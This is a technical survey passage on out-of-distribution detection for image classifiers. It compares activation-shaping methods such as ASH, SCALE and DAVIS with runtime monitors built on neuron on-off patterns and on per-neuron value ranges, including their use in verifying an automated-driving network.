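Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ASH, which needs no statistics from the training data. It takes the activations of a single input and sets the smallest ones, often 90% of them, to zero. There are three versions:

- ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that the total activation stays the same.
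- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the total activation before pruning divided by the total after it.

ASH-B keeps little more than which neurons were strongest, so its output resembles the on-off activation patterns that other detectors compare with stored ones.

On the same ResNet-50 and OOD datasets, FPR95 was 50.3% for ASH-P, 22.7% for ASH-B and 22.8% for ASH-S. Djurisic and colleagues also replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10. At 65% pruning, this gave an FPR95 of 45.4%, still better than the energy score on the original features. This suggests that much of the useful information is in which neurons survive.

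ASH's results, however, depend on how the cut-off is set, which network is used and where the method is applied. When Djurisic and colleagues replaced the separate cut-off for each image with a single one computed from the training data, FPR95 for ASH-S rose to 54.7%. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, ASH-S with 90% pruning had an FPR95 of 52.1%, barely better than the energy score's 54.3%, while ASH-B reached 32.2%. Applying ASH-S in the third of the ResNet's four blocks, instead of after the penultimate layer, reduced classification accuracy to 5%.

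### Rescaling without pruning

SCALE, from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, uses the scaling factor from ASH-S but keeps all the activations:

$$h'_i = h_i \, e^r, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_{h_j > t} h_j}$$

where $t$ is a percentile of the input's own activations, the 85th in their main tests. If a few neurons hold nearly all the activation, $r$ is close to 1. If the activation is spread more evenly, $r$ is larger. Xu and colleagues found that $r$ tends to be larger for ID images, so SCALE raises their energy scores more.

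Multiplying every activation by the same number also leaves the predicted class unchanged, apart from a possible small effect of the constants in the final layer. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the results were:

| Method | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 | Accuracy with modified features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 68.6% | 38.4% | 76.2% |
| ReAct | 66.8% | 26.3% | 75.6% |
| ASH-S | 62.0% | 16.9% | 75.5% |
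| SCALE | 59.8% | 16.5% | 76.2% |

The improvement on far-OOD inputs is large, but even SCALE accepts about six in ten near-OOD inputs. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network for ten epochs, giving more weight to training images with a large $r$. This lowered near-OOD FPR95 to 55.7%, compared with 59.3% after ordinary fine-tuning of the same length.

### Why clipping and pruning can both help

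ReAct reduces the largest activations, while ASH-S removes the small ones and amplifies the large ones. These operations seem to conflict, but both can lower the score of an input whose activation is concentrated in a few neurons, relative to one whose activation is more even. The earlier example with unit weights shows how. Here, the pruning methods keep one neuron out of three, and SCALE computes $r$ from that same neuron:

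| Operation | Logit for OOD input (1, 1, 10) | Logit for ID input (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| ReAct, clipping at 2 | 4 | 6 |
| ASH-P | 10 | 2 |
| ASH-S | 33.2 | 40.2 |
| SCALE | 39.8 | 120.5 |

The scaling factor separates the two inputs. For the OOD input, $r$ is 12/10, or 1.2, so SCALE multiplies its activations by about 3.3. For the ID input, $r$ is 6/2, or 3, so the multiplier is about 20. Pruning alone makes the comparison worse because it removes two thirds of the ID input's activation but only a sixth of the OOD input's.

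ReAct and ASH-S seem to rely on overlapping information, since using both on the ImageNet ResNet-50 gave an FPR95 of 24.9%, slightly worse than ASH-S alone. But their performance differs by image type. ASH-S did better on photographs of textures, with an FPR95 of 11.9% against 47.3% for ReAct, while ReAct did better on pictures of places, at 33.9% against 39.8%.

Researchers disagree about whether pruning activations helps without rescaling the rest. Xu and colleagues argue that it hurts, and in their tests AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations. Djurisic and colleagues found that pruning alone (ASH-P) lowered FPR95 from 58.4% to 50.3% on ImageNet, with smaller gains on both CIFAR datasets.

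Xu and colleagues assume that reducing total activation reduces the energy score. But real weights can be negative, and weak activations may add mostly noise, as Sun and Li argue for weak contributions. The effect of pruning therefore probably depends on the network and on how much is pruned. In both sets of results, rescaling provides most of the benefit of ASH-S.

### What averaging a channel discards

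In a convolutional network, each feature usually summarises a channel, which is a grid of activations showing how strongly each part of the image matches a learned pattern. Global average pooling replaces the grid with its mean. A 2×2 channel with values (8, 0, 0, 0) and one with values (2, 2, 2, 2) both become 2, although the first might come from a clearly visible wheel and the second from a faint texture across the whole image.

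Wan and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images with photographs of textures and found that, in most channels, the CIFAR-10 images had higher peaks at the same mean. Their score, Neural Activation Prior (NAP), measures this difference:

$$S_{\text{NAP}}(x) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{j=1}^{C} \left( \frac{\max(A_j)}{\text{mean}(A_j) + \epsilon} \right)^2$$

where $A_j$ is the grid for channel $j$, $C$ is the number of channels and $\epsilon$ is a constant, set to 1. The channel with a single peak contributes (8/3)², or 7.1, and the uniform one contributes (2/3)², or 0.44.

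NAP is consistent with ReAct, which treats large activations as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution, because ReAct uses channel means while NAP uses peaks within a channel. A texture that weakly activates a whole channel can produce a high mean without a high peak.

NAP works best when combined with another score. Wan and colleagues raise the energy score to a power $w$, raise the NAP score to the power $1-w$, and multiply the two. Average FPR95 fell from 26.6% for the energy score alone to 9.0% on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, and from 62.4% to 34.1% on an ImageNet MobileNetV2. Combining NAP with ASH lowered the MobileNetV2 figure further, to 29.9%. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the values of $w$ they used are also the ones that did best on the OOD test datasets.

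Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, put the lost information back into the feature vector instead of computing a separate score. One version replaces each channel's mean with its peak. The other adds a multiple of the standard deviation within the channel:

$$h_j = \mu_j + \gamma \sigma_j$$

The two example channels have standard deviations of 3.46 and 0, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ their features become 3.73 and 2. Any score that uses the feature vector or the logits can use these values. Hassan and colleagues used ID images with added noise to choose $\gamma$, and got 0.5 for older ImageNet networks, 2 for newer ones and 3 for CIFAR networks.

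### From older convolutional networks to transformers

Most of the evidence for ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE comes from convolutional networks with ReLU activations. Hassan and colleagues tested them on a wider range of ImageNet networks. The table gives average FPR95 over five far-OOD datasets. The last column uses the standard-deviation version of DAVIS, with nearest neighbours on ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B and with SCALE on the other networks:

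| Network | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-S | SCALE | With DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.1% | 34.6% | 39.7% | 25.9% | 24.8% | 22.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.0% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 32.3% | 36.1% | 30.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 61.6% | 51.1% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.5% | 59.1% | 97.9% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 47.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50.3% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 54.5% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
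| Swin-B | 78.5% | 59.4% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 37.2% |

On EfficientNet-B0 and Swin-B, ASH-S and SCALE did worse than random guessing, which has an FPR95 of 95%. ASH-S had an AUROC of 0.165 on Swin-B, so it usually scored OOD inputs as more familiar than ID ones.

Swin-B is the only transformer in the table, so the failures don't follow a simple divide between convolutional networks and transformers. Hassan and colleagues blame newer design choices, including layer normalisation and activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which can output small negative values. The activation function alone doesn't seem enough to cause the failure. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with GELU, SCALE still lowered FPR95 from 69.3% to 48.8%.

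Negative activations may still contribute, because the scaling factor $r$ assumes there are none. With ReLU, $r$ can never fall below 1. With activations (4, 1, −3, −1), dividing the total, 1, by the largest value, 4, gives an $r$ of 0.25, which no longer measures how evenly the activation is spread. Clipping large values doesn't have this problem, which fits with ReAct's improvement of about 20 percentage points over the energy score on both EfficientNet-B0 and Swin-B, although ReAct didn't help on ConvNeXt-B.

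DAVIS made the largest difference on the newer networks. With nearest neighbours, adding the standard deviation lowered FPR95 from 69.1% by about 32 points on Swin-B and from 67.2% by about 28 points on ConvNeXt-B. On ResNet-50, adding DAVIS to SCALE lowered it by only two points. Near-OOD results were similar. DAVIS had an FPR95 of 59.0% on Swin-B, compared with 79.2% for ReAct, and 76.3% on ResNet-50, compared with 78.0% for ASH-S. The comparison slightly favours DAVIS because Hassan and colleagues report its best combination with an existing score for each network.

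Peaks transfer less well than standard deviations. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the peak version with DICE had an FPR95 of 10.5%, compared with 13.5% for the standard-deviation version and 21.7% for SCALE. But on ConvNeXt-B, using peaks with nearest neighbours raised FPR95 from 67.2% to 80.7%.

DAVIS doesn't directly apply to vision transformers that classify an image from a class token, because these networks have no pooled channels. Wan and colleagues adapted NAP to ViT-B/16, one such network, by using the largest attention weight between the class token and the other tokens. This weight measures how strongly the network focuses on one part of the image rather than how strongly a neuron responds. Multiplying this measure by the energy score lowered average FPR95 on ImageNet from 67.4% to 59.9%, and combining it with maximum softmax probability lowered average FPR95 from 61.7% to 54.4%.

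## Matching on-off patterns of neurons against stored patterns

A ReLU neuron is either on, with a positive value, or off, with a value of zero. A layer's activation pattern for an image is a string of bits, with 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off. Pattern monitors store the patterns that training images produce and flag a new image if its pattern is unlike all of them.

Such monitors ignore how strongly each neuron activates. This may discard less useful information than expected, because ASH still beat the plain energy score when Djurisic and colleagues replaced the activations left after pruning with random numbers.

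### A comfort zone for each class

Cheng and colleagues proposed a pattern monitor for driving networks in 2018. Engineers build it after training, in four steps:

1. Choose a layer close to the output.
2. Run every training image through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
3. For each class, store the set of patterns that its images produced.
4. Enlarge each set by adding every pattern within a Hamming distance γ of a stored one.

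The enlarged set is the "comfort zone" of that class. The monitor warns if a new input's pattern isn't in the comfort zone of its predicted class. A scooter misclassified as a car therefore triggers a warning only if its pattern differs in more than γ positions from the pattern of every correctly classified car.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and all the training images of a class produced the pattern 001. At γ = 0, the zone is {001}. Flipping each bit in turn gives 101, 011 and 000, so at γ = 1 the zone is {001, 101, 011, 000}. At γ = 2 it also includes 111, 100 and 010, and only 110 still triggers a warning.

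Without enlarging the set of stored patterns, a monitor for a large layer would warn about too many ordinary images. Suppose each neuron has an independent 1% chance of differing from the closest stored pattern. With 40 neurons, 67% of ordinary images match a stored pattern exactly, but with 200 neurons only 13% do. Cheng and colleagues choose γ using labelled validation images, raising it until the network often misclassifies the images that the monitor flags.

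### Storing patterns in a decision diagram

Forty neurons have about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and enlarging to γ = 2 adds up to 820 patterns for each one stored. To avoid searching a long list, Cheng and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, a compact flowchart that reads the bits in a fixed order and ends in "accept" or "reject". For the set {001, 101, 011, 000}, it works like this:

| First bit | Second bit | Decision |
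|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Accept, whatever the third bit is |
| 0 | 1 | Accept only if the third bit is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Accept only if the third bit is 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Reject |

The two middle rows need the same check on the third bit, so the diagram stores that check once. By sharing checks this way, a large diagram can represent a huge number of patterns in little memory. A lookup reads each bit at most once, so its time depends on the number of monitored neurons, not the number of stored patterns.

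Enlarging the set is also simple and involves ignoring one bit at a time. Ignoring the first bit of 001 gives every three-bit pattern ending in 01, which means 001 and 101. Ignoring the second bit adds 011, and ignoring the third adds 000. Combining the three results gives the zone for γ = 1, and repeating the operation on that zone gives the zone for γ = 2.

The diagram can still grow too large. Its size depends on the order in which it reads the bits, and Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The 2018 paper gives a practical limit of around 200 neurons. For wider layers, its method monitors only the neurons that most affect the output for the class. In the penultimate layer, these are the neurons with the largest weights, positive or negative. The other neurons can take any value, so the monitor misses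 inputs that are unusual only in those neurons.

### Results on digits and stop signs

Cheng and colleagues first tested the monitor on a digit classifier, using a layer of 40 neurons. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column below follows from the other figures:

| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
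| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

The network misclassifies 119 of 10,000 images. At γ = 0, the monitor flags 766 images, including 82 of the 119 errors. At γ = 2, it flags only 60, including 19 errors. Raising γ from 0 to 2 therefore makes a flagged image more likely to be an error, but the monitor then misses about five out of six errors. Both settings are far better than flagging images at random, which would find an error only 1.19% of the time.

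The other test used German traffic signs in 43 classes. The monitor covered only stop signs and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. At γ = 0, it flagged 32.92% of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.13% of those. At γ = 3, it flagged 4.58%, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those.

These percentages would fit a set of 240 images. If so, the monitor flagged 79 images at γ = 0, including 8 errors, and 11 images at γ = 3, including 6 errors. Enlarging the zone would then have reduced the false alarms from 71 to 5, and the monitor would have missed only two more errors, a much better trade-off than on the digits. But a result based on 11 flagged images is very uncertain. The network's overall error rate, 3.27%, doesn't seem to refer to the same images, so we can't use it to calculate what share of the errors the monitor caught.

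Both tests used ordinary validation images, so they measured how well the monitor finds classification errors on familiar kinds of input, not how well it detects OOD inputs. Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on a network that picks out the car ahead on a highway, but gave no detection figures.

### Extending patterns to convolutional layers

A single convolutional layer can have hundreds of thousands of activations, far too many for a decision diagram. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, reduced each channel to one bit and replaced the diagram with a direct search. For each monitored layer, their detector does the following:

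1. Pool each channel into one number, either its highest value or its average. The highest value usually worked better.
2. Set the number to 1 if it is above a chosen percentile, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Compare the resulting pattern with those of all the training images.
4. Use the Hamming distance to the closest one as the layer's OOD score.

Suppose a layer has six channels whose highest values are 8, 2, 0.5, 5, 1 and 3. With a cut-off at the median, 2.5, the pattern is 100101. If the stored patterns are 110001 and 011010, the distances are 2 and 6, so the score is 2. (The paper is unclear about the percentile. Its text takes the percentile over the values within one pattern, as here, while its formula takes a separate one for each channel over a dataset.)

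This is nearest-neighbour scoring with bits instead of real numbers, which takes much less computation. To compare two patterns, a graphics processor applies the XOR operation, which outputs a 1 wherever the bits differ, and counts the ones. Storing one bit per feature instead of four bytes would also shrink the 10.5-gigabyte feature bank for ImageNet to about 330 megabytes.

Unlike the 2018 monitor, this detector ignores the predicted class. If the network classifies an image as a car, the detector compares the image's pattern with those of all training images and accepts it even if the close match is a truck. It is therefore probably less likely to flag familiar objects that the network misclassifies.

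The detector combines several layers, because Olber and colleagues found that the best layer varied with the network and the training data. One version scales the distances and thresholds, subtracts each layer's threshold from its distance and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( d_\ell(x) - \tau_\ell \right)$$

where $d_\ell$ is the scaled distance in layer $\ell$ and $\tau_\ell$ is the scaled threshold. A higher score means a less familiar input. The other version lets each layer vote and follows the majority. On VGG-16, voting worked best with nine layers. On ResNet-50, going from three voting layers to nine lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 76.4% in one set of tests, so adding layers can also add noise.

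### A test with three datasets

Olber and colleagues use OOD images to tune the pooling method, the percentile and threshold for each layer, and the choice of layers. If these images came from the same dataset as the test images, the results would be little evidence of how well the detector handles new kinds of input. The tests of ODIN and of the full Mahalanobis detector have this weakness.

They therefore followed a protocol by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little that uses three datasets. The network learns from one, engineers tune the detector to separate that dataset from another, and the test uses a third as the source of OOD images. For example, a detector for a CIFAR-10 network might be tuned on handwritten digits and tested on clothing. Seven datasets gave 308 experiments for each method. The table shows average AUROC by training dataset, where STL10 and TinyImageNet are collections of everyday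 photos:

| Training dataset | VGG: patterns | VGG: Mahalanobis | VGG: ODIN | ResNet: patterns | ResNet: Mahalanobis | ResNet: ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.925 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.760 |
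| STL10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 0.758 | 0.889 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 | 0.833 | 0.818 | 0.832 |
| All | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.856 |

On VGG, pattern matching had the highest average of all the methods tested, mostly because of its results on STL10 and TinyImageNet. On ResNet, its average was almost the same as ODIN's, but pattern matching did much better on digits and clothing, while ODIN did much better on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. ODIN would therefore have been the better choice on this ResNet for a system that processes colour photographs. Pattern matching was weak on CIFAR-100 with both networks.

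The comparison also favours pattern matching somewhat, because Olber and colleagues tried 16 configurations per network and kept the best ones. On VGG, accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 83.3%, and only two configurations beat the Mahalanobis detector's 82.3%. On ResNet, seven beat the detector's 78.9%.

Pattern matching took 8 milliseconds per image on VGG and 15 on ResNet, compared with 3 and 8 for the energy score. A system running at ten frames per second has 100 milliseconds per frame, so pattern matching is fast enough on comparable hardware. The Mahalanobis detector took 217 milliseconds on VGG and 86 on ResNet, though slow timings for this method may be due to the implementation.

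The need for OOD tuning data is harder to avoid. Engineers could set the final threshold from ID images alone, for example by accepting 95% of them, but they would still need some way to choose the percentiles and layers. The three-dataset protocol makes the evaluation more realistic but still requires OOD data for tuning.

### Allowing for small changes in the input

Hamming enlargement treats all neurons alike. A tiny change in lighting can switch off a neuron with a value of 0.01 but probably not one with a value of 5. Setting γ = 1 allows either to flip. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) calculates which neurons can flip.

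The method takes a layer, which can be the input image itself, and a maximum change Δ. For every training image, it computes how far each monitored neuron's value could move if every value in the chosen layer changed by up to Δ. Suppose a neuron computes $2a - b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.8$, so its value is 0.2. If Δ is 0.1, then $a$ can range from 0.9 to 1.1 and $b$ from 1.7 to 1.9, so the neuron's value can range from $2(0.9) - 1.9 = -0.1$ to $2(1.1) - 1.7 = 0.5$.

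The monitor then stores 1 for a neuron if its whole range is above the on-off threshold, 0 if none of it is, and "don't care" if the range crosses the threshold. The example neuron can be on or off, so it gets "don't care". If its two neighbours have ranges of 0.5 to 1.2 and −0.8 to −0.2, the monitor stores 1, "don't care", 0, which covers the patterns 110 and 100. Hamming enlargement of the original pattern, 110, would also add 010 and 111, which changes of this size cannot produce.

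Ten "don't care" bits stand for 1,024 patterns, but the decision diagram handles them easily by skipping those bits.

The method comes with a proof that the monitor never warns about an input if some training input is within Δ of it on every value in the chosen layer. When that layer is the image itself, this means that every pixel value differs by at most Δ. The guarantee covers slight changes in brightness, but moving the camera a little can change pixels along the edges of objects by far more than Δ. The proof doesn't guarantee a warning for inputs that are far from the training data, and it doesn't establish whether the network's prediction is correct.

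Cheng tested the monitor on a laboratory race track, with a network that plans a vehicle's path from camera images. In ordinary conditions, the standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs and the robust one on 0.125%. At ten frames per second, that would average one false alarm every 16 seconds for the standard monitor and one every 80 seconds for the robust one. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed "roughly the same", but gives no detection rates.

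Some monitors in the same study had no false alarms but rarely warned about anything. Loose bounds could cause this. The calculation finds each neuron's range separately, so it includes combinations of values that can't occur together, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. Wide ranges produce many "don't care" bits, and a zone with enough of them accepts almost any pattern.

Cheng also describes monitors that use two bits per neuron, which divide its values into four intervals. Hamming distance is less meaningful for these monitors because moving from the second interval (01) to the third (10) flips two bits, while jumping from the first (00) to the third flips only one.

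### What a "genuine" warning proves

Cheng and colleagues argue that when their monitor reports an unseen pattern, the report is "always genuine". They contrast this with statistical detectors, whose guarantees hold only with some probability, and suggest that this certainty would make their monitor easier to certify for safety-critical use.

A warning at γ = 0 guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced the same pattern in the monitored neurons. With a larger γ, it guarantees that none produced a pattern within distance γ. A warning does not show that the prediction is wrong. On the digits, the network correctly classified 89% of the flagged images at γ = 0 and 68% at γ = 2.

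A warning doesn't mean that the input is out-of-distribution either. All the flagged digits were ordinary validation images, so each of those warnings was a false OOD alarm. The monitor can even flag an image from the training set, because it doesn't store patterns from images that the network misclassified.

The absence of a warning proves even less than a warning does. A scooter that activates the same neurons as some car in the training data passes the check, and no theorem limits how often this happens. Engineers can only estimate the number of missed inputs by testing, and for a safety case these misses matter more than the certainty of each warning.

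The warnings are also useful in aggregate, even without a guarantee about individual images. If unseen patterns become more frequent over weeks of driving, the conditions have probably changed, and the developers may need to collect new data and update the network.

### Learning patterns that predict errors

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, use activation patterns to predict directly whether a network's answer is correct. They run the network on labelled images, record the activations of one layer and train a decision tree to predict correctness from them. Each path through the tree gives a rule such as "if neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off, the network correctly answers 1". During operation, the tool labels each of the network's predictions as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

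One rule for the digit 2 uses the on-off states of 15 neurons. The network correctly recognised a 2 in 94.7% of the test images that satisfied the rule, but the rule covered only 18.4% of the correctly recognised 2s. Another rule, based on neuron values, predicted errors with 80% precision and found 30% of them. Such rules can overfit when errors are scarce. In an experiment with CLIP, Gopinath and colleagues had only 97 misclassified images for training and testing combined. One error rule was right every time on the training images but only 36% of the time on the test images.

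Gopinath and colleagues can also try to prove a rule with a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples. For the digit 2 rule, they limited the search to the ranges of pixel and neuron values seen in the supporting training images. The solver ruled out six of the nine other digits as possible answers but ran out of time on the remaining three. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) similarly looks for the smallest pattern that guarantees a class, and uses estimates to make fewer slow calls to the solver.

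These proofs concern the network's output, so they don't solve the OOD problem. If a scooter matches a verified pattern for "car", the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it as a car.

### How much information the bits keep

Two papers from 2026 examine what on-off patterns contain, although neither tests the monitors of Cheng and colleagues or Olber and colleagues. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the sign of each neuron in the last hidden layer and classified new images by a vote among the training images with the closest patterns. They trained 540 networks on digits and the two CIFAR datasets. When the network was deep and wide enough, this vote was about as accurate as the full network.

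They then altered the signs and sizes of the activations separately. Flipping 20% of the signs in every hidden layer reduced accuracy to about chance. When they replaced every size with a random number but forced each layer to keep its original signs, a CIFAR-10 ResNet still had 93% to 95% accuracy. With the same change, a simpler ReLU network without a ResNet's skip connections lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy.

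So the bits carry most of the information about the class, at least for small images. This supports using them to check whether an image resembles its predicted class. But an OOD detector also needs information that the class doesn't depend on, and a pattern that is good for recognizing cars could be the same for a car and a scooter.

A more direct test comes from Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. Their detector counts how many values fall outside the ranges recorded in training, and in one experiment they varied which values it used. One option was the share of positions in each channel that are on. For the earlier 2×2 channels, (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), this share is 0.25 and 1. AUROC on two ResNet-18 networks was:

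| Values used | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of channel switched on | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.872 | 0.721 |
| Lowest value in channel | 0.943 | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Highest value in channel | 0.933 | 0.897 | 0.875 | 0.758 |
| Penultimate features | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |

On-off information alone was the best option for far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 and close to the best on CIFAR-100, but it was clearly the worst for near-OOD inputs on CIFAR-100. The choice of layers explains only part of that gap. The penultimate features did best, but the lowest and highest values also did better than the on-off information, and they came from the same convolutional layers. These on-off shares contain more detail than the single bit per channel that Olber and colleagues use, so one bit might do even worse.

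Patterns also don't reflect extreme values. Activations of (3, 2, 0, 0) and (300, 200, 0, 0) both give the pattern 1100. The scaled-up noise images of Hein and colleagues show the same problem across a whole network. Once such an image enters its final linear region, scaling it further doesn't switch any neuron on or off, so its pattern stays the same however large its activations become. A monitor that accepts the image at that point will also accept every larger version.

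## Checking each neuron's value against its recorded range

A detector can catch extreme activations that on-off patterns miss by recording each neuron's highest and lowest values in training and flagging any value outside that range. This detector is called a box monitor because the ranges of two neurons form a rectangle. Two groups proposed it independently. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) wanted to detect new classes in *Outside the Box*, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) needed the ranges for a formal proof about a driving network in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*.

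### Building and using the boxes

Henzinger and colleagues build the monitor from a trained network in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the neuron values in a layer near the output.
2. For each class, keep the vectors of the images that the network classified correctly.
3. Group the vectors of each class into clusters.
4. For each cluster, store the minimum and maximum value of every neuron.

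During operation, the monitor accepts an input if its vector lies inside at least one box of the predicted class. Otherwise it warns.

In the paper's two-neuron example, five training inputs of one class produce the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). With a single cluster, the box is [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. The monitor accepts a new input at (0.03, 0.35) but rejects one at (0.03, 0.45), because 0.45 is above the second neuron's maximum. The other class's box is [0.30, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51]. The monitor accepts an input at (0.40, 0.48) if the network predicts this second class, but rejects it if the network predicts the first.

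Clustering matters when a class has several typical appearances, such as front and rear views of cars. If these produce values near (1, 1) and (5, 5), a single box would also accept (1, 5) and (3, 3), but two small boxes would reject them. The clustering algorithm, k-means, requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, so Henzinger and colleagues keep adding clusters until another one improves the fit by no more than a chosen fraction, usually 7%.

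Smaller boxes also reject more ordinary inputs. Widening the boxes can reduce these false alarms. In a test on a digit network with five known classes, widening them by 9% removed all the false alarms.

### What the monitor guarantees

Henzinger and colleagues state two propositions. The first is that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it, because that input's vector of neuron values lies inside its own cluster's box. As with the pattern monitor, the guarantee doesn't cover misclassified training images.

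The second applies only once the boxes have converged, meaning no further input from a known class would enlarge them. The monitor then accepts every correct prediction, so any input it rejects does not belong to the predicted class.

Convergence is hard to establish because it concerns every input the system could ever receive. Even if the last thousand images didn't enlarge a box, the next one might. If a neuron's values are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the next value is equally likely to take any rank among all the values so far. After $n$ training images, the next value sets a new minimum or maximum with probability $2/(n+1)$. With 6,000 images per class, 40 neurons and one box, up to 1.3% of ordinary images would fall outside the box. With 1,000 images and 84 neurons, up to 17% would.

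The traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, and the boxes did not converge well enough. Henzinger and colleagues used fewer clusters for this dataset and widened the boxes by 10%.

They also simulated a converged record by adding the test images of the known classes to it. This necessarily eliminated false alarms, and detection of new classes often barely changed. The result suggests that more data can reduce false alarms without making the boxes too loose, at least on these datasets.

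### Tests with held-out classes

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor by training networks on the first few classes of a dataset and treating the remaining classes as unfamiliar. They varied the number of known classes and used datasets of digits, clothing and traffic signs, as well as CIFAR-10. This test is more realistic than giving images of clothing to a network trained on digits, because the unfamiliar images come from the same source as the familiar ones.

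The comparison method rejected inputs whose top softmax probability was below 0.9 or 0.99. It worked poorly when the network was trained on few classes. A network trained on three classes of clothing gave most images, including unfamiliar ones, probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Watching several layers helped most when there were few known classes. In that case, the combination detected more than any single layer, whereas with many known classes the last hidden layer was nearly sufficient. The monitor accepted an input only if every watched layer accepted it, so each extra layer could only add warnings. On digits, most of the added warnings were correct.

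The check takes two comparisons per neuron for each box. On a laptop, monitoring took 2.1 seconds for 10,000 digits and 9.2 seconds for 12,630 traffic signs, or about 0.2 and 0.7 milliseconds per image. The on-off pattern monitor took 17 seconds on the digits when monitoring only one layer, and ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. Building the boxes is slower, since clustering the digit vectors took 159 seconds and recording the ranges took another 8.

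### Adding limits on pairs of neurons

The box in the two-neuron example accepts (0.04, 0.39), although no training input had high values on both neurons. An octagon, another shape from program analysis, records each neuron's range and also the range of the sum and of the difference for every pair of neurons. The largest sum among the training inputs in the example is 0.39, so an octagon rejects this point, whose sum is 0.43.

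Octagons are slow to compute because a layer of 40 neurons has 780 pairs. On the digits, octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, while boxes in four layers took 2 seconds, detected more new classes and raised fewer false alarms.

This comparison favours boxes in practice, but it doesn't show that pairs of neurons are uninformative, because the octagons were applied to only one layer. An octagon lies inside the box around the same vectors, so in the same layer it flags every input the box flags and may flag others, including more ordinary inputs.

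### Supporting a proof about the later layers

A box can also serve as an assumption in a formal proof. Cheng, Huang and colleagues examined a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for a vehicle. They wanted to prove properties such as "if the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

Proving this for every possible image is impractical. Such a network can have millions of neurons, and a proof that allows every combination of pixel values fails on images without any texture, which no road camera would record. So Cheng and colleagues verify only the last few layers, starting from the box of values that the training images produced. A solver searches for a vector $v$ that satisfies both conditions:

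$$m_i \le v_i \le M_i \ \text{ for every neuron } i, \qquad g(v) \in S_{\text{risk}}$$

where $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the recorded minimum and maximum, $g$ computes the remaining layers and $S_{\text{risk}}$ is the set of forbidden outputs. If no such vector exists, no input inside the box can produce a forbidden output. This approach is called assume-guarantee verification. The proof assumes that values stay inside the box, and the monitor checks this assumption during driving. When the monitor warns, the guarantee no longer applies to that input.

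This part of the proof still holds when the monitor misses an OOD input whose values fall inside the box, because the proof covers all values in the box. However, the guarantee applies only to the property proved.

The condition "if the road bends right" adds a weakness, because nobody can write it as a formula over pixels. Cheng and colleagues instead train a small classifier to recognise right bends from the same late-layer values, and the solver checks only vectors that this classifier labels as right bends. The proof doesn't cover any right bends the classifier misses. The classifier could miss more on unfamiliar roads, and the training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway.

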